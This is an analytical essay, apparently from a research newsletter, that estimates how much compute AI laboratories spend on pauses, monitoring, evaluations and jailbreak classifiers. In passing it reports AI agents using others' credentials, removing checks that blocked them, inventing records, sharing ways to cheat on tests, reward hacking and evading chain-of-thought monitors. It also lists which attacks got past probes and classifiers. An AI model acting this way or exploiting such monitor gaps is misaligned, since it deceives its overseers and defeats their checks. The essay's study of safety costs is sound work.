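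OpenAI's August post does not put a price on its pause, so this example uses invented numbers. Take a cluster of 100,000 AI chips and a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Two weeks contain 336 hours. If the pause leaves half of the chips idle, the cost is

chips × hours × price × fraction idle = 100,000 × 336 × $3 × 0.5 = $50.4 million

If every chip stood idle, the cost would be $100.8 million.

The rental price represents the value of the work the chips could have done. The laboratory pays for the hardware whether or not it uses it, so a pause does not add this amount to its bills, and even saves a little electricity. If the laboratory owns the chips, it could instead count what it paid for them. At $40,000 per chip, including a share of the building, and a working life of five years, each chip costs about 91 cents an hour, and the same idle time costs about $15 million.

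That lower figure is useful for accounting, but it probably understates the loss, because a laboratory buys chips expecting its research to be worth more than the chips cost. The rental price can be misleading too, because the laboratory could hardly lease out part of a secure research cluster for two weeks at short notice.

The fraction of machines left idle is the hardest number to estimate. OpenAI said in September that its RL pause "did not halt all research", and the company carried out smaller training runs and evaluations during the hold on its largest run. The September pause also covered internal inference, so it may have left more machines without their usual work. But the attack tests needed a great deal of compute, and some of it may have come from machines the pause had freed.

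Other work can reduce the cost considerably. Suppose the laboratory finds jobs for four fifths of the idle chips, and an hour of this work is worth 70 percent of what it replaced. The laboratory then loses 30 percent of the value on those chips and all of it on the rest:

$50.4 million × (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) = about $22 million

The cost could be lower still if the laboratory had planned to run the replacement jobs later anyway. It has then mostly reordered its work, and can later use the time saved for the training it postponed. Anthropic's delay works partly in this way. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

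A release can be late even if the chips stay busy. If a new model would bring in $10 million a day after running costs, a laboratory that releases it two weeks late loses $140 million in that period, nearly three times the cost of the idle chips. The laboratory recovers much of this if it can keep selling the model for two weeks longer than planned, but little if a rival releases its next model on schedule and takes the customers.

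The August pause seems not to have delayed OpenAI's next release. Sam Altman said the company still expected to ship new models soon and that the slowdown affected "further-out releases". By Amodei's account, Anthropic lost more by holding back Mythos. He wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reports.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

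A pause can also prevent losses. According to thezvi, Anthropic once had to rewind part of Mythos's training because of a serious alignment mistake. Redoing two weeks of training on the whole cluster would lose as much chip time as leaving the whole cluster idle for two weeks. Incidents that affect other organisations take staff time too. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

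### Comparison with a year of monitoring

How a pause compares with the 20 percent overhead depends on how much of the cluster's work OpenAI monitors. If monitored inference takes up half of the cluster's capacity over a year, for example, monitoring uses 20 percent of that half, or 10 percent of the cluster's capacity.

| Case on a cluster of 100,000 chips | Chip-hours lost or used | Value at $3 per chip-hour |
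|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause, other work for most idle chips | Equivalent of 7.4 million | $22 million |
| Two-week pause, half the chips idle | 16.8 million | $50 million |
| Pauses totalling 25 days, half the chips idle | 30 million | $90 million |
| Two-week pause, all chips idle | 33.6 million | $101 million |
| One year of monitoring | 87.6 million | $263 million |

A year of monitoring costs about five times as much as the two-week pause with half the chips idle, so such pauses would have to total 73 days to match it. OpenAI's two-week RL pause and its 11-day September pause lasted 25 days in total, about a third of that, although they affected different work and probably left different numbers of chips idle.

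The comparison depends heavily on how much inference the laboratory monitors. If monitored inference took up only a tenth of the cluster, a year of monitoring would cost about $53 million, nearly the same as a two-week pause with half the chips idle.

A late release can also make a pause cost more than monitoring. At the assumed earnings of $10 million a day, a two-week pause that delayed a release by about three weeks would cost as much as the year of monitoring in the table, if the laboratory never recovered the lost sales. Monitoring can also delay releases if it takes chips away from training. Ten percent of the cluster over a year equals 36.5 days of work by the whole cluster. But a laboratory can plan for this steady loss by renting more chips or starting a run earlier. A sudden pause may stop the run that the next release depends on, and extra chips help little until that run can restart.

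## What share of a laboratory's compute goes to safety

OpenAI's 20 percent estimate is for monitoring compute relative to the compute used for the inference being monitored, but some press accounts presented it as a share of everything the company runs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) correctly described it as extra compute relative to the monitored workloads, but the next sentence referred to "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* shortened it to "a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring", without specifying what the 20 percent is a percentage of. Xataka warned that OpenAI was not claiming to devote a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment.

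Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, came closer. In a post that the newsletter thezvi quotes, he took the figure as 20 percent of "research inference compute". That base is too broad, because OpenAI's August rules exempted RL without tools and work on weaker models from monitoring. The newsletter's author gives the correct base in one passage but later writes of 20 percent of "inference costs", which would also include everything OpenAI runs for its customers.

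### Converting the overhead into a share

Count all of a laboratory's compute apart from monitoring as 1. Let m be the fraction of it that is monitored inference, and o the monitoring overhead. Monitoring then uses o × m, and the laboratory's total compute is 1 + o × m, so

monitoring's share of total compute = o × m ÷ (1 + o × m)

At an overhead of 20 percent, monitoring takes at most one sixth of a cluster's compute, not one fifth. If a cluster ran only monitored inference, each unit of inference would need 0.20 units of monitoring, so monitoring would take 0.20 ÷ 1.20, or one sixth, of the total. Laboratories also use compute to pretrain models and adjust weights, so their share is lower.

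OpenAI has not published m. One way to estimate it is to multiply three fractions:

m = research's share of compute × agentic inference's share of research compute × coverage of that inference

Agentic inference means inference by models that use tools. In research it consists of RL rollouts with tools, agentic evaluations and the coding agents that staff use. If research takes 70 percent of compute, agentic inference takes 40 percent of that, and the laboratory monitors 80 percent of the agentic inference, then

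m = 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.224

share = 0.20 × 0.224 ÷ (1 + 0.20 × 0.224) = 0.0448 ÷ 1.0448 = 4.3 percent

On the same assumptions, Mollick's reading would give 5.3 percent of the cluster if all research inference were agentic. Taking 20 percent of all inference, including customers', would give about 10 percent. Twenty percent of the whole cluster would be nearly five times the earlier estimate.

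All three fractions are assumptions. The evidence is fairly good for the first, weak for the second and mostly verbal for the third.

### How much compute goes to research

The 70 percent is based on figures for 2024, which are now dated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI development, worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. It estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development that year and $1.8 billion on inference, mostly to serve its users. Research and development took about 74 percent of the combined total.

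Part of the $5 billion depends on an accounting assumption. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Counting only the $1 billion would lower research's share to 69 percent, while assuming a three-year spread would raise it to 77 percent. The documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

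Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in its own products makes a bigger difference, because it runs on compute that these figures presumably leave out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that including this compute might raise OpenAI's total for 2025 by around 25 percent. If the same was true in 2024, research took only 59 percent of the larger total. But OpenAI does not control this compute and could not reassign it to monitoring, so there is a good case for leaving it out.

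Newer figures exist for total compute spending but not for research's share of it. According to the same article, OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Research's share may have fallen since 2024, because serving more paying customers takes more inference, or it may have held steady if OpenAI put most of the new compute into RL. The low case below uses 50 percent to allow for a substantial fall.

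### How much of the research is agents at work

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs, the ones that produced their released models. At all three, the final runs accounted for less than half of the spending. If AI research were instead one enormous training run, m would probably be small, because much of such a run is pretraining, which involves no actions to monitor.

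| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final training runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final training runs, Denain and Wu mostly estimated how many arithmetic operations each model's training took, then converted these into dollars using assumed chip speeds and rental prices. The results have wide margins of error. About 40 percent of MiniMax's training total came from one video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

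The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Agentic inference could account for much of this spending, but these categories don't show how much. A small pretraining experiment involves no more agent activity than a large one, and a laboratory can generate synthetic data without giving a model any tools.

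In 2024 the agentic part was probably well below 40 percent. Epoch AI assumed that turning a base model into one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o-series, took 1 to 30 percent as much compute as training the base model. The 40 percent figure is therefore right only if compute for RL and agents has grown much faster than compute for pretraining since then. Nearly all the rules and pauses of 2026 concern RL or models with tools, which suggests that it has.

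Coding agents are a visible part of that growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day at the prices outside developers pay, up 62 percent from September, and that the 90th percentile was $23,000. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers using an average of $5,000 a day (both numbers are invented), they would use about $1.8 billion of inference a year at list prices. That is less than 4 percent of a $50 billion compute budget, and OpenAI's own cost would be lower. In the middle case, agentic inference in research takes up 28 percent of the compute not used for monitoring, so RL rollouts and evaluations would have to account for most of that share.

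The share also depends on whether compute is measured in arithmetic or chip time. RL does less arithmetic per hour of chip time than pretraining, as Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates, because much of it is inference. Agentic inference therefore takes up a larger share of a laboratory's chip time than of its arithmetic. Monitors take up a smaller share of chip time than of arithmetic, because they mostly process text rather than generate it. A monitor that does 20 percent as much arithmetic as the agent may occupy the chips for less than 20 percent as long. OpenAI did not say which unit its estimate uses.

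### How much of that activity OpenAI monitors

OpenAI has described its monitoring coverage qualitatively. In November it wrote that it monitors frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments with tools. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors all RL runs, evaluations and tool environments for models at least as capable as Astra, but only "most" workloads for weaker models that are still more capable than GPT‑5.5 Thinking.

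"Most workloads" could mean a large or small share of the compute. If OpenAI monitors nine small experiments and leaves out one large run, it covers 90 percent of the workloads and perhaps half the compute. It is more likely that the monitored share of compute is higher than the share of workloads, because the rules are strictest for the most capable models, which also tend to take the most compute to run. Zvi Mowshowitz judged in August that the monitored work was not everything but was "most of what counts".

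Gaps in practice, however, reduce coverage. If a tenth of the traffic goes unreviewed, as METR and Redwood Research found may have happened with Codex, a laboratory that plans to cover everything covers only 90 percent. The middle case assumes 80 percent coverage, which may be somewhat low for November and high for early August.

### Low, middle and high estimates

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
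|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research's share of compute | 50% | 70% | 80% | Assumed, with 2024 as a guide |
| Agentic inference's share of research compute | 20% | 40% | 60% | Assumed |
| Coverage of that inference | 50% | 80% | 100% | Assumed, with OpenAI's descriptions as a guide |
| Monitoring overhead | 20% | 20% | 20% | OpenAI's estimate of August 2026 |
| m | 0.05 | 0.224 | 0.48 | Calculated |
| **Monitoring's share of total compute** | **1.0%** | **4.3%** | **8.8%** | Calculated |

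The low and high cases change all three assumptions in the same direction, so the true share is more likely to be near the middle than at either end. The share changes almost in proportion to each assumption. If agentic inference takes 20 percent of research compute instead of 40 and nothing else changes, the share falls from 4.3 to 2.2 percent.

The overhead could also differ from 20 percent. OpenAI's figure is an average for the work it monitored in August, and NDTV Profit reports that frontier RL runs and Codex traffic now skip the first screen, which uses little compute. In the middle case, an overhead of 10 percent would give a share of 2.2 percent, and 30 percent would give 6.3 percent.

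The estimate leaves out customer use. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said in August that the cost reflected internal research. OpenAI now also monitors some outside use. To include customers, a laboratory can calculate o × m separately for each kind of work and add the results before dividing. Suppose customers account for the other 30 percent of compute in the middle case, and OpenAI monitors half of their traffic. If probes filter out nearly everything and the overhead is 2 percent, the total share rises only from 4.3 to 4.6 percent. If the overhead is as high as it is for research, the share rises to 7 percent. A laboratory with many customers therefore has a strong reason to monitor their traffic with filters that use little compute.

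### The same share in money and chips

At $50 billion a year, 4.3 percent is about $2.1 billion. The low case is $0.5 billion and the high case is $4.4 billion. These are full-year rates. OpenAI only expanded its monitoring in August, so it will have spent less than this in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. The middle share for monitoring would be about 73,000 of those. Epoch AI put the cluster that trained GPT‑4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. OpenAI would therefore be using as much computing power for monitoring alone as it could use to train a model like GPT‑4.5, and probably more by now, since its total compute has grown.

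In 2024, final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute, or about 7 percent of its total compute. If that proportion still holds, monitoring in the middle case is a small part of the whole budget but uses about three fifths as much compute as the final training of every model the company releases.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but these suggest that few researchers would stop using the agents if running them took 20 percent more compute.

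### What laboratories have disclosed

These estimates are necessary because OpenAI has described its shift towards safety mostly without numbers. Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no amount or starting level. A laboratory could say the same whether its safety share had risen from 1 to 2 percent or from 5 to 10. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to a team working on the control of far more capable AI, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never fulfilled the pledge, so that figure is not a guide to the present share.

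Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company now monitors its training runs, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). His statement is about what OpenAI monitors, not how much compute the monitoring takes. OpenAI also said that it was reviewing logs of agent activity back to January 2026. That review presumably uses current compute to examine inference that finished months ago, so while it lasts, monitoring takes a larger share of current compute than the formula gives.

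OpenAI reports that the workweeks it recorded for safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase among its major research areas. It attributes the rise to new hires and to researchers who moved from other work. The growth rate alone does not show what share of research time went to safety and alignment. For example, if they took 10 percent in January, and all other areas stayed the same size, their share in September would be about 16 percent. The change in compute may have been quite different, because a few people can launch a very large run.

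Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap of July 2026 acknowledges that evaluation and monitoring may affect productivity, but gives no figure comparable to OpenAI's 20 percent, according to Xataka. Anthropic has also moved technical employees to safety and security work, but this does not show what share of its compute goes to safety. Xataka mentions similar documents from Google DeepMind and Meta but quotes no cost from them. A critic writing on thezvi claims that SpaceX, which owns xAI, does not even have a safety team. That would imply a safety share close to zero, but the claim is not a company disclosure.

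Even a published percentage would be hard to compare between companies, because some laboratories are part of much larger businesses. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025 and that Google DeepMind used slightly under half. Suppose Google DeepMind used 2 million and 4.3 percent of those were used for monitoring. That would be 86,000 chips, but only 1.7 percent of Google's total. The same problem applies to Meta, which uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute and use it mainly for their own models, so their totals are easier to define.

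Estimates of total compute indicate how the monitoring burden would vary between laboratories. Anthropic probably had 1 million H100-equivalents or more at the end of 2025, and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. At the middle share, Anthropic would need at least 43,000 of them for monitoring, and xAI between about 26,000 and 30,000.

OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by disclosing what share of its total compute goes to monitoring. If the share were 2 percent, for example, m would be 0.02 ÷ (0.20 × 0.98), or about 10 percent. Proposals for compute disclosure would require figures of this kind.

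### What safety evaluations cost

Safety evaluations use compute in addition to what is spent monitoring them. OpenAI describes three ways of measuring alignment: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models at work, and auditor agents that search for misbehaviour. It doesn't say how much compute each one uses, but its descriptions show what the amount depends on.

For a fixed set of tasks, the cost is a product:

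cost = tasks × attempts per task × checkpoints × set-ups × cost per attempt

A laboratory tests several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, because behaviour can change during training. It also tests several set-ups, which are combinations of instructions, tools and surrounding software, because a model may behave well in one product and badly in another.

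ExploitGym has 898 tasks. If a laboratory tests four checkpoints in two set-ups, with five attempts at each task, it needs 35,920 attempts. The numbers of checkpoints, set-ups and attempts per task are invented, as are the costs per attempt in this table.

| Kind of task | Cost per attempt | Cost of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Short question with a written answer | $0.05 | about $1,800 |
| Agentic task of moderate length | $50 | $1.8 million |
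| Long agentic task | $500 | $18 million |

Task length matters most because it can change the cost ten-thousandfold, while the other factors usually change it much less. At list prices, $500 is about a fifth of what the median OpenAI researcher's agents used in a day in October, so an attempt that costs that much is not extravagant by the company's standards.

OpenAI's plans will probably raise several of these factors at once. The company says it is extending its evaluations to more kinds of surrounding software, realistic research workloads and longer interactions. Its tests for the GPT‑6.2 models already cover agents that bypass explicit refusals, mislead users, take destructive actions, obey unauthorised requests from other agents or break the company's rules for model behaviour, and each of these behaviours needs its own tasks.

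The rarer a failure is, the more attempts a laboratory needs to observe it. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the laboratory needs about 3 ÷ p attempts, where p is the probability of the failure in each attempt. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, that means about 3,000 attempts, or $150,000 at $50 each. If it misbehaves once in 100,000, that means about 300,000 attempts, or about $15 million. Comparing two models' failure rates would take many more attempts, because a single observed failure gives little information about the rate.

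Auditor agents can get around this problem by adapting each attempt to the model's last response, which lets them look for the conditions under which a rare failure becomes common. OpenAI's auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records to replace lost data. The search has no natural end, so the laboratory must decide how much compute to give it. When a finding exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a new test from it. Repeating that test on the next model takes much less compute than another search would.

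OpenAI also tests models on recorded conversations, removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. If the conversation involves tools, a second language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original commands. Starting in the middle saves the compute needed to reproduce the earlier part, though running the second model offsets some of the saving. Inconsistencies in the imitated responses can also reveal the test to the model being tested.

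OpenAI has to keep updating these tests because a more capable model may detect that an environment is artificial when its predecessor did not. The laboratory has to make the environments more realistic and check whether the results still predict behaviour in real use. This work takes staff time, and the checks also use compute because they require further runs.

Any yearly total is speculative. Suppose a laboratory runs 30 evaluations of the size in the table on each of six models a year. At $50 an attempt, this costs about $320 million, or 0.6 percent of a $50 billion compute budget. At $500 an attempt, it costs $3.2 billion, or 6.5 percent, which is more than monitoring costs in the middle case. The lower figure seems more realistic for the fixed tests, because not every evaluation needs long tasks, but that figure excludes the auditors.

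### The whole safety share

Monitoring uses 4.3 percent of compute and evaluations use 0.6 percent, for a total of about 5 percent. The full safety share also includes containment and safety research. These would have to use another 5 percent of compute, or $2.5 billion a year at OpenAI's planned spending, for the safety share to reach 10 percent. OpenAI has not published figures for its attack tests or alignment research.

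What counts as safety work is also partly a matter of choice. OpenAI now applies alignment techniques at more stages of RL, for example by training models to be more honest about what they have done. This makes a model both safer and more useful to customers, so the compute could count as safety research or product development. A hacking test can measure both a danger and a selling point. The smaller training runs that OpenAI carried out in August, while its largest run was on hold, tested its safeguards but may also have taught the company how to make better models. A laboratory that counted all such work as safety could report a much higher share than one that counted none of it.

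Pauses in other work also distort the share. Suppose safety work uses 5 of a laboratory's 100 units of compute, and the laboratory then suspends capability research that used 40 units and leaves those machines idle. Safety work still uses 5 units, but its share of the 60 now in use is 8.3 percent. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in August, when safety and alignment work had priority in the move to secure environments and other Astra workloads had to wait.

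## Whether monitoring will get cheaper or more expensive

The estimate that monitoring takes about 4 percent of a laboratory's compute is based on an overhead of 20 percent, which could change quickly. Anthropic cut the overhead of its filters against customer misuse from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent in roughly a year. But monitoring a model during training is harder, and OpenAI's newest models are harder to monitor than the ones before them. Total monitoring compute could also rise even if each hour of agent activity takes less compute to check, because laboratories may have many more hours to check.

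### How Anthropic cut the cost of its filters

Anthropic's filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give dangerous help it would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system in which one language model checked the customer's request and another checked the answer as Claude wrote it. Running both on all traffic added 23.7 percent to inference compute.

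Attackers could still get past the old system with disguised requests whose answers looked harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It resisted attacks better but used 50 percent more compute than the old system. They then reduced its compute use in stages.

| System | Compute used (2025 system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per million attack queries |
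|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier reads both | 150 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Small model screens, larger model checks what it flags | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe screens, larger model checks what it flags | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 |

A newer classifier model and more efficient software cut the compute to about a third, even with the classifier still reading everything. Most of the remaining savings came from screening. A model about a third of the classifier's size read all the traffic and passed on about 10 percent. It accounted for 77 percent of the remaining cost, because it still had to read everything. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that 77 percent, and the probe also passed on less traffic, about 5.5 percent. Together these two changes explain the last step in the table:

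27.8 × 0.23 × (5.5 ÷ 10) = 3.5

The figure of about 1 percent comes from *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's announcement of the work. It is consistent with the paper, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent. But it describes the compute the system would add to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, while Anthropic's month-long trial used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a larger model's compute. If Sonnet needed a fifth as much compute as Opus, for example, the same classifier would add about 5 percent. Part of the fall from 23.7 percent may therefore come from comparing the classifier with a larger model.

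The cheaper system was at least as hard to break in these tests, although its low vulnerability rate is based on a single successful attempt out of 198,000.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared the two kinds of check on prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks and asked Gemini models to classify the same prompts. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the Gemini models.

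The probe chosen for further tests had an error score of 2.6 percent, against 2.0 percent for Flash as a classifier and 3.7 percent for the smaller Flash Lite. The score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Running the probe first and using Flash only when the probe was uncertain gave a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide, so the ranking by error could change with more data, but the difference in cost is far too large to be due to chance.

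The average score hides some large weaknesses. These are the shares of attacks that each method missed:

| Kind of attack | Simple probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Request inside a very long text | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversation that gradually turns harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
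| Request that another model rewrote as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole text, so a short harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. The chosen probe largely solves this problem by using the highest score from any short stretch of text. This is encouraging for monitoring agents, whose rollouts can be very long. But the chosen probe missed about twice as many attacks as Flash when the conversation turned harmful gradually or another model had rewritten the request. During training, a laboratory needs to find behaviour that develops over many steps or takes an unfamiliar form.

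Each probe works with the activations of a particular model, so a laboratory also has to train new probes for new models, and may have to retrain them as RL changes the weights. Kramár and colleagues used 22 times as much compute to train a probe on very long texts as on short ones, though this compute is needed for each probe, not for each rollout.

### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire applied the method to reward hacking, which is closer to what laboratories look for in training. It averaged the activations in each of two groups of simple synthetic coding examples, then subtracted one average from the other to find a pattern that accompanies cheating. It then looked for internet text that produced the same pattern. One match was a passage about manufacturers that design computers to do well on speed tests and not in ordinary use, which suggests that the pattern represents something broader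 than cheating at code.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that language models miss when reading the chain of thought, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training examples. Their compute savings should be similar to those of other probes. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small language model used as a classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

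OpenAI already has a language model read all its frontier RL traffic. Goodfire, which sells tools for studying the inside of models, calls review by a second language model "slow and prohibitively expensive". That may be true for smaller companies, but it is too strong for a company of OpenAI's size.

Even an accurate probe might save little compute as a first screen for reward hacking, because the behaviour is so common. Goodfire found it in 50 to 96 percent of rollouts when it ran three leading open models on three sets of agent tasks. A perfect probe would pass all of those rollouts on to the reviewer, which would still have to read at least half of the traffic. Anthropic's filter saves so much compute because nearly all customer requests are harmless.

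Goodfire suggests using the probes to stop a run while the hacking is in progress and to find broken or impossible tasks for a laboratory to repair before it continues training. That could save more compute than screening does, because a task repaired once may stop producing alarms in thousands of later rollouts.

### Known misuse and unknown misbehaviour

The fall in Anthropic's overhead to 1 percent is not a good reason to expect OpenAI's 20 percent to fall as far. Anthropic can describe in advance what its filter should block. For example, its written rules allow an explanation of school chemistry but forbid help with scaling up production of restricted chemicals. A language model turns such rules into many training examples, and a fairly small classifier can learn from them.

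Misbehaviour by an agent is harder to specify. Deleting a folder is fine if the task was to clean up old files, but serious if the user had said to leave them alone. To tell the difference, the reviewer needs the instructions, the permissions and often the earlier steps. Some misbehaviour is also hard to anticipate. Few laboratories, for example, would have written training examples about agents that set up a message board to share ways of cheating on a test.

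The difference should shrink as laboratories gain experience. Sharma and colleagues suggest that their written rules could also cover misaligned behaviour by models. Once investigators understand a new kind of incident, a laboratory can generate examples of it and train a probe to catch the next one. Laboratories would then use the compute-intensive search mainly for behaviour that nobody has described yet. They would still need it, because the filters catch only known kinds of behaviour.

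Some savings do not depend on knowing what to look for. If OpenAI could match Anthropic's threefold saving from newer models and better software, the reviewer's compute in the earlier invented example would fall from 0.15 to 0.05, and the overhead would fall from 20 to 10 percent without skipping any traffic.

### Longer runs, more agents and stronger reviewers

Monitoring overhead per rollout can rise as runs get longer. Suppose a reviewer checks an agent after every 20,000 tokens and rereads the entire history each time. If the agent writes 200,000 tokens, the reviewer processes 1.1 million in total. If the agent writes 400,000, the reviewer processes 4.2 million, nearly four times as many. Storing results from earlier checks avoids this repetition but takes up memory, and a summary of the history may leave out an important step.

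Running more agents creates more activity to monitor and sometimes increases the monitoring needed per agent. OpenAI's researchers often run coding agents in several sessions at once, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. If agents can communicate, a reviewer that reads one transcript may see only a harmless part of a joint plan. Comparing every pair of agents quickly becomes impractical, since going from 100 agents to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. Monitoring the channels between agents would be more sensible, but it could miss channels that agents improvise, as the agents did in July.

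The volume of transcripts is already large. Goodfire notes that Anthropic's investigation of its own cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million of them. At an average of 2,000 tokens each, that would be nearly a trillion tokens. ITPro cites a price index that stood at 99 cents per million tokens in early September, and at that price having a model read them all would cost about $950,000. But transcripts of long agent runs can be far longer. At an average of 200,000 tokens, reading the same number of transcripts would cost about $95 million.

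The same index was above $2 in June, so the price roughly halved in three months. Cheaper inference lowers the total bill but not the monitoring overhead, because the costs of the agents and their monitors fall in the same proportion.

The monitors also have to improve as the agents do. OpenAI used GPT‑5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents, according to AI News, and has since tuned its monitoring instructions for the newer GPT‑5.6 Sol. If the monitor grows in step with the agent, the percentage overhead stays about the same. A laboratory that keeps an old monitor while its agents grow will report a lower percentage overhead but probably miss more. Kramár and colleagues warn that using an equally capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost.

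### The monitorability tax

The compute needed to catch misbehaviour also depends on how much the monitored model reveals. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a publication by OpenAI researchers, defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from its reasoning or other internal state. The necessary information has to be present, and the monitor has to understand it. The reasoning can still leave out steps the monitor can fill in, so a monitor that knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can follow a long multiplication that skips that step.

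The monitorability score rewards a monitor both for catching the behaviour and for not raising false alarms. In some of the tests, the model attempts each problem 30 times in its normal form and 30 times with a change that might alter its behaviour, such as a hint towards a wrong answer. The score then depends on whether a monitor can tell when the change had an effect. Measuring monitorability this way therefore takes compute too, at 60 attempts per problem.

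Longer reasoning tends to give a monitor more to work with. OpenAI's researchers found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's capability and be easier to monitor, but that it uses more inference compute. They call this extra cost the monitorability tax:

monitorability tax = (compute used by the smaller model ÷ compute used by the larger model) − 1

Suppose the larger model uses 100 units of compute on a task. The smaller model uses half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens, so it uses 150 units, a tax of 50 percent over the larger model.

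The monitoring overhead does not include this tax and can fall even when the tax raises total compute. If monitoring takes 20 units for either model, switching from the larger model to the smaller one lowers the overhead from 20 percent to 13 percent but raises the total from 120 units to 170. The reviewer may also need more compute to read the longer text. If its work triples along with the number of tokens, monitoring takes 60 units, the overhead is 40 percent and the total is 210. A laboratory that makes its models much easier to monitor could therefore report either a lower or a higher overhead.

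### Harder-to-monitor models

OpenAI's recent models have moved in the opposite direction. Its safety assessment of GPT‑6 Astra found that the model's chain of thought revealed less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. According to thezvi's account of OpenAI's assessment of GPT‑6.2 Astra, that model was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests.

These measurements can mislead. Guan and colleagues found that an apparent fall in monitorability during one RL run was statistical noise, which arose because the model had largely stopped showing the behaviour they were testing for. They published a correction in April 2026, before OpenAI released either Astra model, so this error probably does not explain the later results.

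Zvi Mowshowitz expects that monitoring the chain of thought will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He accepts that, for now, monitors that also see the model's actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. This matters because OpenAI's reviewer reads both the chain of thought and the actions. A model that hides its reasons still has to run a command to break into a server. Monitoring actions is less useful when the model misbehaves by doing less than it could, such as by deliberately failing a test.

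If models become harder to monitor, each incident caught costs more, even if the monitoring budget stays the same. Suppose monitoring costs $10 million in a year with 100 serious incidents. The cost per incident caught is about $111,000 if monitoring catches 90 of them, and about $167,000 if it catches only 60.

Each incident that the existing check now misses costs even more to catch. Suppose the laboratory adds a second check at the same price, and it catches 60 percent of the 40 missed incidents. That is 24 more, at about $417,000 each, and the two checks together still catch only 84 of 100. If both checks depend on reasoning that the model no longer writes down, the second may find almost nothing.

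The laboratory should therefore add checks that use different evidence, such as actions, network logs or activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a language model made less similar mistakes than two language models did, and worked better together. Extra probes would add little to the overhead, but searching network logs more often could add a lot.

### Overhead, coverage and total spending

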